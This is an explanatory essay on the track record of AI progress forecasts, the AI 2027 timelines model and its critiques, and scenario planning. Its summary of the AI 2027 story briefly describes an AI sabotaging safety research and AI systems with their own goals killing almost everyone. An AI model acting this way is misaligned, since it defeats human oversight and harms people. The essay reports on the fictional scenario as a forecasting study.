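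The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether debate could bring people with opposing views closer to agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made their own forecasts, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and specialists. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of specialists, and the combined groups debated again before participants submitted new forecasts. The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030.

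After months in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and specialists still disagreed substantially about the risks from AI. The organisers wanted to know whether people who were accurate in the short term held different views about long-term risk. By mid-2025 they could score 38 near-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall, so their scores give an outsider no reason to trust one group's view of catastrophe over the other's.

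Both groups had been too slow on AI. They underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and a reading test called QuALITY.

The institute is trying to collect better forecasts through LEAP, a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and elsewhere who make precise forecasts every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The experts still disagree widely on some questions. When asked in 2025 whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, a quarter of them put the chance at 81 percent or more, and another quarter at 30 percent or less.

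The panel has also underestimated how fast capabilities would improve. For example, on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent on one set of problems soon after the survey closed.

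### The record since 2025

Todd, who sits on the LEAP panel, scored 18 months of forecasts in October 2026, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. A forecast that what they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

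Todd underestimated how quickly AI would improve on the FrontierMath benchmark, even though he expected faster progress than most of the panel did. In August 2025 he predicted that the best AI would score 32 percent by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. The best score reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026.

Forecasters also underestimated progress on long tasks. METR measures the length of tasks, by how long they take humans, that AI completes 80 percent of the time. Most forecasters expected this length to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Todd had predicted six hours by the end of the year, which still looked about right when he wrote.

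Revenue also grew faster than expected. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue would reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies may have been too high.

He gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also treated benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line. If a score goes from 2 percent to 4, a straight line gives 6 and then 8, but if the score is doubling, the next values are 8 and 16. After correcting both mistakes in late 2025, he forecast more accurately.

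"Almost everyone" is a little too strong, though. The 421 people in the 2025 survey did fairly well on benchmarks:

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Level when people forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 = human experts) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
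| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the starting levels changed because OpenAI announced results for a new model, o3, while the survey was open. The participants were unusual, since most had heard of the survey through a newsletter or social media account about AI, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Even so, they underestimated revenue by almost half.

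Participants who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later. One reason, according to Epoch AI, is that people who expect the same scores can still disagree about what those scores imply, as the *AI 2027* team and Narayanan and Kapoor do. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, too, short-term accuracy didn't show whose long-term view was right.

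AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to show the opposite of Todd's result. The website grades famous public predictions about AI and had settled five by September 2026. Only one, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, was correct. The other four overestimated how quickly AI would advance, including Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

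The two results are compatible. The website collects the most prominent predictions, which are likely also the boldest. Three of its four misses were about AI doing people's jobs, while Todd mostly scored predictions about test results and revenue. A yes-or-no grade also doesn't show how wrong a prediction was. The website counts Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025 as a miss, just like the one about radiologists, although AI was writing most of the code at some leading companies by late 2026.

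### How far to correct for the error

In several separate exercises since 2021, with different forecasters and different tests, experts expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Someone who reads a typical expert forecast of what AI will be able to do next year should therefore probably expect it sooner. For example, a security agency told that AI will probably acquire a dangerous skill in two years should prepare for it to happen in one.

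The correction should stay modest. Todd's examples are less independent than they look, because mathematics, programming and revenue all reflect the same acceleration after 2024. If that acceleration ended, anyone still adding a correction would overshoot. Good forecasters also learn from their mistakes. Someone like Todd has already fixed this one, so a planner who adjusted his forecasts would be correcting for it twice. Some forecasters also overestimated progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65 percent of the pace in their own scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75 percent.

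The case for correcting forecasts of AI's effects on society is much weaker. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by late 2026, and they were right. Participants in the 2025 survey expected public concern about technology to rise much more than it did. More capable tools also don't automatically produce more results. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites a study, reported by Ars Technica, that found AI coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people still had to review the code.

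Revenue is the main evidence that AI's effects aren't slow. Companies don't usually spend tens of billions of dollars on something useless, and they spent it sooner than even enthusiastic forecasters expected. But the money could come from many small uses that barely show up in national statistics, or from firms trying out tools they will later drop. Combined revenue can also beat forecasts while a single company falls short. In October 2026, TechCrunch reported that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections.

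OpenAI raised its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in 2025. Forecasters had given this only a 30 percent chance, mainly because they underestimated how much models could help people without expert training. Their error is a good reason to expect dangerous capabilities earlier, but it doesn't show how dangerous AI will be. Whether anyone uses these capabilities to cause a disaster also depends on safeguards, how many people want to do so, and the practical work that remains after getting the advice. Faster progress also leaves less time to make AI systems safe, but it doesn't show how difficult that is.

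### What is easier and harder to predict

Sarma and colleagues rate several signals by how consistent and independent the evidence for them is. They rate trends in computing power and investment highest, along with the general shift towards earlier timelines. Scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's size, data and performance, are in the middle, and specific dates for AGI and forecasts of economic impact are at the bottom. Together with the scored forecasts, these ratings suggest a rough order of reliability, although they don't measure accuracy themselves.

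Computing power and investment are the easiest parts of AI progress to predict. The computing power used to train leading models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Companies order chips and build data centres in advance, so some of next year's capacity is already visible under construction, though a financial crash could still break the trend. The more than $300 billion a year that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta are spending is also evidence of what they expect, but a firm may invest because it fears falling behind a rival, whatever it thinks about AGI.

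Forecasts of benchmark scores have been the next most accurate, at least over one year. The median forecasts in the 2025 survey were close for FrontierMath and RE-Bench, and off by 7 to 20 percentage points on the other tests. Errors are much larger over five years, as the LiveCodeBench Pro forecast showed.

Revenue and business use are harder to forecast. Forecasters got the direction right, but their estimates of the amount can be off by a factor of two within a year. They came closer on use at work. Most LEAP forecasts implied that AI would assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7 percent.

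Wider economic effects are even harder to forecast. Forecasters were right that little would change in 18 months, but so was anyone who assumed that this year would look like last year. We don't yet know whether forecasters can predict when growth or employment will start to change, because neither has. They also can't extend an agreed model, because economists and AI researchers lack a shared theory of how AI will affect the economy.

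These exercises include almost no scored forecasts about politics. The closest is the question about public concern, on which the median answer was more than three times too high. Laws and international agreements may depend on a handful of leaders, an election or an accident, which gives forecasters little to extrapolate from.

Forecasts of catastrophe are the hardest to assess because there is no set of similar cases to check them against. In the 2023 survey, between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. If extinction doesn't happen, that does little to show whether 10 percent was a better forecast than 0.1 percent, since survival was the likely outcome under both.

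### Limits that more data may not remove

Longer records will help with the upper part of this list, but perhaps not much with the questions that matter most for transformative AI.

AGI hasn't arrived, so nobody has a track record of predicting it. It may also arrive only once, and one event isn't enough to tell whether someone's probabilities are reliable. If AGI comes in 2031, we won't know whether a forecaster who gave that year a 10 percent chance had good judgment or was lucky.

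Benchmarks also become less useful as models approach the top score. On MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, human experts score around 90 percent. GPT-3 scored about 43 percent in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86 percent in 2023. Later models scored so close together that the test barely distinguished them. Researchers then have to write a harder test, and forecasters lose the trend they were extending. High scores can also be misleading when test questions have leaked into a model's training data. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Contributing mathematicians learned this only when OpenAI announced o3's score.

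Skill on short-term questions also may not transfer to long-term ones. AI systems have made short-term questions much easier to answer. In the summer of 2026, the best AI forecasting systems on Metaculus scored within 0.26 points per question of a team of ten professionals, down from a gap of about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that the 2026 gap was too small to distinguish from chance. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* urges caution about ForecastBench, another comparison of humans and AI, because the questions scored so far lean towards short horizons and topics with plenty of data. The objection is reasonable, though Good Judgment has an interest in making it because it sells superforecasters' services.

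Policymakers need answers to conditional questions, such as whether a treaty would make an accident less likely. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists these among the kinds of question that AI forecasters have yet to show they can answer well. The answers are hard to score, whether they come from humans or machines, because we can observe what happens with the treaty or without it, but not both.

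Prediction markets share some of these problems. Traders may not want to lock up their money for decades, so few people bet on distant events. A wealthy investor could then move the price fairly cheaply, perhaps to make AGI seem closer and raise the value of an AI company.

Finally, forecasts can change what they predict. Gordon Moore, a founder of the chipmaker Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular rate. Semiconductor firms came to use that rate as a schedule for their research because they expected competitors to keep up with it. This helped the trend continue, and Moore himself later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

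A forecast that AGI is near could likewise bring it closer by attracting money and researchers, or delay it by leading governments to regulate. This makes warnings hard to score, since the most useful ones are the ones people act on. If a forecaster warns of a disaster and a government prevents it, the warning will look like a mistake in the forecaster's record.

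## Checking a forecasting model: the AI 2027 timelines

Nobody can score a forecast about 2030 yet, but outsiders can check the reasoning behind it if the forecasters publish their model. The *AI 2027* team published its model and code in April 2025. A critic soon found mistakes, and the team has since rebuilt the model, moved its forecast dates both earlier and later, and graded its own predictions.

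### The story and its date

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story about OpenBrain, a fictional American AI company, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In early 2027 they take over OpenBrain's coding, and China steals the company's best model. AI then automates the rest of AI research, and by about the start of 2028 it is superintelligent, meaning much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

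Staff find signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, and a committee votes on whether to slow down. If the race continues, AI systems with goals of their own kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other ending, OpenBrain uses a delay of a few months to make its AI safe. The team also tried to write an ending in which humanity took much longer to make AI safe. Co-author Eli Lifland said in an August 2026 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode *50*) that they had trouble making the international politics of that version realistic.

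When the team began writing, Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion, the burst of rapid progress after AI takes over AI research, was 2027. By publication it was 2028. Scott Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept the earlier date because Kokotajlo still thought 2027 was the most likely single year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Other members of the team had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that the team thought there was about an 80% chance of slower progress. Many readers missed this, and in November 2025 the team added a note about it to the top of the website.

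The AI 2027 team worked on its timelines model and its story at the same time, rather than calculating a date first and writing the story around it. The team used the model mostly to explain its reasoning and check that 2027 was plausible, and estimated that it put about 5 percent as much effort into the model as into the story. A mistake in the model therefore weakens the published case for 2027, but someone could still find the story plausible for other reasons.

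### How the time-horizon method works

The original model predicted when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do the coding in AI research about 30 times as fast as a person and much more cheaply. The team focused on coding because AI that can do it could speed up the research that produces better AI.

The simpler of the model's two methods starts from the *time horizon*, METR's measure of the longest tasks, in human working time, that AI can usually complete. In early 2025 the best AI could complete 15-minute tasks 80 percent of the time. Each forecaster chose the time horizon that a superhuman coder would need, extended the trend in time horizons until it reached that length, and added a few months for the AI to become cheap enough. The model then moved the date earlier because AI would help with some of the research.

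The forecasters disagreed widely about the time horizon needed. Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half of human work, while Lifland chose ten years.

They also had to decide on the shape of the trend. Lifland recalls giving a 45 percent chance to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time. He gave another 45 percent to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last, and 10 percent to growth that slows down.

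In the superexponential version, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The time for n doublings is therefore:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

Ten doublings would turn 15 minutes into 256 hours, or about a month and a half of full-time work. They would take about 29 months on this curve, compared with 45 months if every doubling took 4.5 months.

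The accelerating curve also makes the disagreement between Jurkovic and Lifland matter much less. Ten years of work, at 2,000 hours a year, is 80 times as long as a month and a half, so reaching it takes about six more doublings. These add 28 months if each doubling takes the same time, but only about eight months on the accelerating curve.

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds 45 months. The curve fits infinitely many doublings into that period, and the time horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028 whatever its starting value. One Reddit user tested the model by changing the starting time horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. On this curve, making the starting horizon 60 billion times shorter delays the predicted arrival of a superhuman coder by only about 15 months. In the full simulation, the most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026.

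Lifland argues that AI's time horizon will eventually become infinite. He thinks AI will eventually be better than the best humans at tasks of every length, and then no task will be long enough to bring its success rate below 80 percent. For the horizon to become infinite, its growth must at some point become faster than exponential.

He also thinks that going from one-minute to five-minute tasks requires many new skills, whereas someone who can manage a 100-year project already has most of the skills needed for a 500-year project, such as noticing mistakes and changing plans. Neither argument shows when the acceleration starts or how strong it is. Lifland set its strength mainly using his own judgment of how hard various jumps in task length would be, and he calls this one of the method's biggest limitations.

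### What the critic found

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the model and its code.

One objection was that the team had weak grounds for choosing this curve. For example, the team had pointed out that companies now release models sooner after finishing them. But that would mean models were finished further apart than their release dates suggest, so progress was slower than it looked. Lifland agreed to drop the argument. The team had also cited METR's finding that the doubling time was 3.5 months in 2024 and 2025, compared with seven months since 2019. The shorter doubling time might show continuing acceleration, but it could also reflect a shift to a faster steady trend, or a temporary boost when companies began training models to work as agents.

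The model also left out important uncertainty. It drew most of its inputs at random from a range, but it always started at exactly 15 minutes and made each doubling 10 percent shorter than the last. The curve reaches infinity in 90 months if each doubling is 5 percent shorter, but in 30 months if each is 15 percent shorter.

Titotal then ran part of the model backwards to compare it with the past. The model included a formula for how much AI tools speed up AI research. Applied to earlier years, it implied that by 2025 progress was about two-thirds faster than in 2022. Jurkovic himself estimated that AI tools had sped up progress on algorithms by 3 to 30 percent. With the speed-up included, the central superexponential curve didn't match the historical time horizons either.

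The team preferred its other method, "benchmarks and gaps". It was supposed to predict when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, the set of machine learning research tasks, and then add time for the skills that the test doesn't measure. The write-up showed a curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used the forecasters' own guesses for the date instead. One forecaster's most likely date was well before the range that the fitted curve gave.

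Finally, titotal drew six curves that someone could defend with the same data, without endorsing any of them:

| How the trend continues | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling is 20 percent shorter than the last | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s superexponential curve, with Jurkovic's inputs | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The fast growth of 2024–2025 continues steadily | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
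| Growth accelerates gently, as in the data since 2019 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off | Never | Never |

METR had only 11 data points at the time, too few to choose between two different accelerating curves that Titotal fitted to them almost equally well. By 2030, one curve gave an infinite time horizon and the other gave a time horizon of a few months.

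Later data have narrowed the range. No company had announced a superhuman coder by December 2026, so the two fastest curves were wrong. Progress has so far been faster than METR's long-run trend. The 80 percent time horizon rose from 15 minutes in early 2025 to three hours in April 2026, doubling about every four months. *AI 2027* had started from a slightly slower doubling time of 4.5 months. But progress could still level off, and METR's tasks are becoming too easy to measure the best models well.

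### The reply

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes and promised to correct most of them, but they rejected titotal's overall verdict. They still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility and thought their model was the best available, so they challenged others to build a better one. They first wrote that the criticisms would not significantly change their median dates, but later edited the reply to say that the criticisms might.

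Lifland was already working on a new version of the model when the critique appeared. The new version treated the 10 percent as uncertain and let the acceleration start later in many simulated futures. His date for a superhuman coder became about two years later, moving to 2030 on the method he preferred. Titotal welcomed the first change but saw no evidence for the delayed acceleration, and pointed out that the team still hadn't tested the model against past data.

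They also disagree about how complicated a model should be. Titotal thinks that every extra input needs evidence, because a modeller who guesses enough of them can get almost any answer. Lifland thinks a forecaster should make a best guess about every factor that matters. He has a point, since leaving out AI's help with research amounts to assuming that it has no effect. But a simulation turns guesses into a precise date, which readers may mistake for a measurement. The best protection is to change each guess and see how far the date moves, as the Reddit user did.

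Forecasters within the project had disagreed from the start. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the timelines forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected. Titotal also advised people to choose plans that still work if their picture of AI's future is badly wrong.

### Later, then earlier

In December 2025 the team replaced its original timelines model with the AI Futures Model. It forecasts when AI will reach the Automated Coder milestone, at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. News reports treated these forecasts as a major retreat from *AI 2027*. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that their views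 had shifted gradually and that they had never been confident in 2027 as the date.

By April 2026 their dates had moved earlier again, to mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons. METR had improved its measurements, and the newest models had kept up the fast pace since 2024. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his to 4.5.

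Kokotajlo also changed the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings his date forward by about six months. It was based on his judgment of a single AI system, and another forecaster using the same forecasting model could have kept the requirement at three years.

### Forecasting from coding uplift

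In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other methods in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, largely because nobody knew which time horizon to aim for. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they trust most, uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. An uplift of 2 means programmers work twice as fast.

The simple version of the uplift method assumes that the gain, which is uplift minus 1, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 in August 2026, an uplift of 20 at Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

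log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 4.2 doublings, and 4.2 × 5 ≈ 21 months

Twenty-one months from August 2026 is May 2028.

The choice of target matters less here than it did for time horizons, where the two targets that Jurkovic and Lifland chose in 2025 differed by a factor of 80. Replacing the uplift of 20 with 32, the full model's median at Automated Coder, adds less than four months.

Estimates of the present uplift vary much more. In a METR experiment from early 2026, AI made programmers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast. METR thinks this is too low, because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part and risk having to work without it. In an internal survey in April, Anthropic's staff gave estimates with a geometric mean of 4 (a kind of average that limits the effect of a few very high answers). AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for all the labour in AI research,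 and the figure for coding alone is presumably higher.

If each estimate is treated as the uplift in August 2026, the simple model gives these waiting times for an Automated Coder:

| Source of the estimate | Uplift | Gain doubles every 5 months | Gain doubles every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR experiment, low end | 1.04 | 44 months | 31 months |
| METR experiment, high end | 1.2 | 33 months | 23 months |
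| Greenblatt, all AI research labour | 1.7 | 24 months | 17 months |
| Kokotajlo's median | 2 | 21 months | 15 months |
| Anthropic staff survey | 4 | 13 months | 9 months |

The gain in the bottom row is 75 times the gain in the top row, but at five months per doubling the dates are only about two and a half years apart. A mistake in the doubling time matters more, since doubling it doubles the wait. Someone who wants to improve this forecast should therefore measure uplift repeatedly in the same way, even if the measurements are always somewhat too high or too low.

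Nobody has done this well yet. Kokotajlo's doubling time comes partly from two Anthropic surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 over seven months. Taken literally, these figures mean that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubled every two months. The team lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the model behind the second survey was unusually strong for its date, and Kokotajlo settled on five after considering the views of Lifland and Greenblatt. The doubling time is still correct if staff overestimated the gain by the same factor in both surveys, but growing enthusiasm for the tools may have increased the overestimate. The surveys also differ, because the first figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding agent. Any such survey calls for caution, since programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

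The revenue method has different weaknesses. Although the leading company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on an index that combines many benchmarks, revenue also depends on how much computing power a company sets aside for customers. Forecasters also still have to guess how much an Automated Coder would earn.

The uplift, revenue and time-horizon methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods. They concede that they may have unconsciously chosen numbers that supported their existing views. The methods also all assume that recent trends will continue until AI can do nearly all coding. If the last tenth of the work is much harder than the rest, all three dates will be too early.

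After combining the methods and adding their own judgment, the forecasters still disagreed:

| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10 percent chance by | Median | 90 percent chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, which the team had not made clear in earlier forecasts. Lifland's date is later partly because he expects the model to contain mistakes that nobody has found. He had made the same allowance with the original model, which gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder when his own median was 2030. In August he thought his date looked better than the model's. His median changed little during 2026 compared with his range of more than 40 years.

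### Grading the story

The team also compares the scenario with events by estimating how fast each measurable quantity is growing relative to the scenario and averaging the results. In August AI Futures Project put the average at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace, depending on which quantities are included and how they are averaged, up from the 65 percent that Lifland and Kokotajlo first reported. At 75 percent, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

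An average like this can obscure the most important measure, uplift, which had made only 17 percent of the predicted progress in the first grading. A critic writing for Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, objected that the 65 percent came mainly from benchmark scores and data centre construction, which don't directly measure how useful AI is. A member of the *AI 2027* team replied that the leading companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario. Uplift was also behind partly because the team had lowered its estimate of what uplift had been in early 2025. Still, the scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research, so a low score for uplift should count for more than a high score for data centres.

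The team found more mistakes in its predictions about how people would react. In the story, China "wakes up" in mid-2026, merges its AI projects and makes computing power a national priority. AI Futures Project concluded that this had not happened, although Chinese models did trail the American leaders by about six months, as the scenario predicted. In the story, OpenBrain has also secured itself by then against major criminal groups and disgruntled employees, a standard the team doubts Anthropic or OpenAI has reached. The team's largest numerical error was about public attention to AI, which had hardly risen in the survey it had chosen as a measure. The team suspects the survey was a poor choice, because AI seems much more prominent to its members than it did a year earlier. But they spend their time among people who follow AI, so the survey is probably the better guide.

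Outsiders have reached similar conclusions. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises a December check by MIT Technology Review, which found the scenario largely correct on revenue, electricity use, data centre spending, coding and hacking, but much less accurate on society, the economy and regulation. The magazine also cited Johannes Haus, a consultant who split the scenario into 66 testable claims and estimated that events were moving at about 70 percent of the pace it described.

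### The November surprise

The August forecasts were out of date within three months. On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after its staff had spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

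Both numbers are very uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up of 1.3 or of 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's main calculation gave 1.9, other reasonable analyses of the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. Outsiders can't check the reasoning the way titotal checked *AI 2027*, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The month before, Google DeepMind had reported no significant acceleration of its own.

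Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. The company had said only that it might cross it soon. If the acceleration keeps compounding, what she calls a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* five days after METR's report. They calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. Everyone on the team now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed progress. This milestone, which is harder than the Automated Coder, is reached when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. In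 August, even Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

The August model put the chance of a speed-up this large by November at less than 4 percent. Either something unlikely happened, METR's estimate is too high, or the model was wrong. The team mostly suspects the model was wrong, but could not work out which part.

This makes the new dates hard to use. One date, February 2027, comes from rerunning the old model and keeping only the simulated futures in which AI provides a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026. Such runs were rare, and they came from a model that had just failed. The date became later when the team also required the runs to match an estimate for May. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. They extended trends in AI's research skill, the share of work it has automated, and the speed-up that staff report. The research-skill extrapolation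 is a simplified version of the old model, so it may share that model's mistakes, and the other two rely on what AI companies and their staff say about themselves. A planner should take 2027 much more seriously than before METR's report, but most of the change comes from one partly secret assessment of one company.

### Timing and the rest of the trajectory

Between December 2025 and August 2026, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians both moved about two years earlier, and they moved again in the November update. Over the same period, much of the story's account of the technology held up. AI companies automated coding before most other work, their revenue and data centres grew enormously, AI became very good at hacking, and Chinese companies stayed some months behind. Someone who read the story in 2025 and started building ways to monitor how AI companies use their own models would have been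 working on the right problem, whether the Automated Coder came in 2027 or 2030.

*AI 2027* did well at predicting what companies would build and how much they would spend, but worse at predicting how governments and the public would respond. A trajectory is therefore not always easier to predict than a date. Someone who had put off campaigning for AI legislation until the public became alarmed, because the story showed that happening soon, would have lost time.

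The boldest parts of the story also remain untested, because they are set in 2027 and later. Lifland recalls giving only about a 10 or 20 percent chance that the AI would develop the particular goals it has in the story. Accurate predictions about data centres in 2026 don't make those goals any likelier.

The mistakes about timing and about people's reactions don't cancel out either. If capabilities arrive roughly on the story's schedule but better security doesn't, real companies will be in a worse position than OpenBrain, the fictional one. In the story, China steals OpenBrain's model even though it had already protected itself against criminals and insiders by mid-2026.

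## Whether to bet on one scenario

An official who found *AI 2027* plausible in 2025 could have walked her colleagues through the story month by month to see where their plans would fail. She could have hedged by moving a tenth of her budget into emergency measures and spending the rest as before. Or she could have bet on the story by cancelling every project that would finish after 2027. Walking through a scenario takes little more than time. Hedging against it wastes some effort if it never happens, and betting on it helps only if it does.

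People often confuse describing a scenario with predicting it or betting on it. One reader who commented on the AI Futures Project blog mistook a description for a firm prediction and then expected its author to bet on it. The reader told Kokotajlo that he had given everyone "a year left", or maybe two, and argued that anyone who believed the story would be starting a campaign group and perhaps a TikTok channel. Kokotajlo answered that the team had always published probability distributions, that advocacy wasn't his skill, and that other critics were accusing him of panicking.

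Planners can describe futures without betting on any of them. *AI Scenarios 2030*, published by the British government's science office (GO-Science) in June 2026, combines six major uncertainties into five scenarios. The scenarios leave out anything the British government might do, so that officials can test policies against them. They also overlap, because the office expects the real future to contain elements of each.

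### What writing out a scenario can reveal

AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that many proposals fail when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they help. A call for democratic, multinational development of AGI may have no details. A plan to retrain workers, copied from earlier waves of automation, becomes hard to defend when its author has to say which jobs people will move to and how soon AI will do those too. Plans to beat China to AGI often don't cover what happens after winning. The article quotes the writer Gwern, who asks what the winner would do with a one-year lead. It could sabotage Chinese projects, license the technology to China, or enjoy the growth until China caught up.

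Stories also show when a plan depends on people ignoring their own interests. Two countries that sign a treaty after racing to build AGI will probably look for ways to break it. Stories can show, too, that a proposal misses the main problem. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has to choose between running an AI it doesn't trust and losing its lead to a rival two months behind. A law that makes AI companies liable for harm would do little to change that choice.

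The exercise changed the team's own plans. While writing a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause before either has a superhuman coder, they realised that much of the technology for checking compliance didn't exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and made this work a higher priority in the present. An arms control specialist might have noticed the gap without a story, but the team hadn't. They didn't have to believe any of the story's dates to learn this.

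The method suits grand plans better than small measures. Liability, for example, might prevent some careless product releases even if it can't stop a race. To judge a measure like that, the team suggests looking for a scenario in which it matters, then asking how likely that scenario is and how far the author had to stretch plausibility to reach it.

The team considers anchoring the biggest risk of writing a scenario. People judge events more likely when they can easily imagine them, and someone who has spent months writing about a future can imagine it easily. *Rise of the futurists* (2020), from the Washington think tank Brookings, warns that anchoring is more likely when planners work from a single scenario. A story also hides how confident its authors are, because a narrator can't easily say that the government takes over the AI companies "with 38% probability". The team's remedy is to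 write several scenarios with different starting points, and to favour policies that would work in many other plausible worlds.

### The case against betting

A detailed story can be improbable even when every step in it is likely. Suppose a story has six steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is 0.8⁶, or about 26 percent, so a reader who finds each step convincing should still expect at least one to fail.

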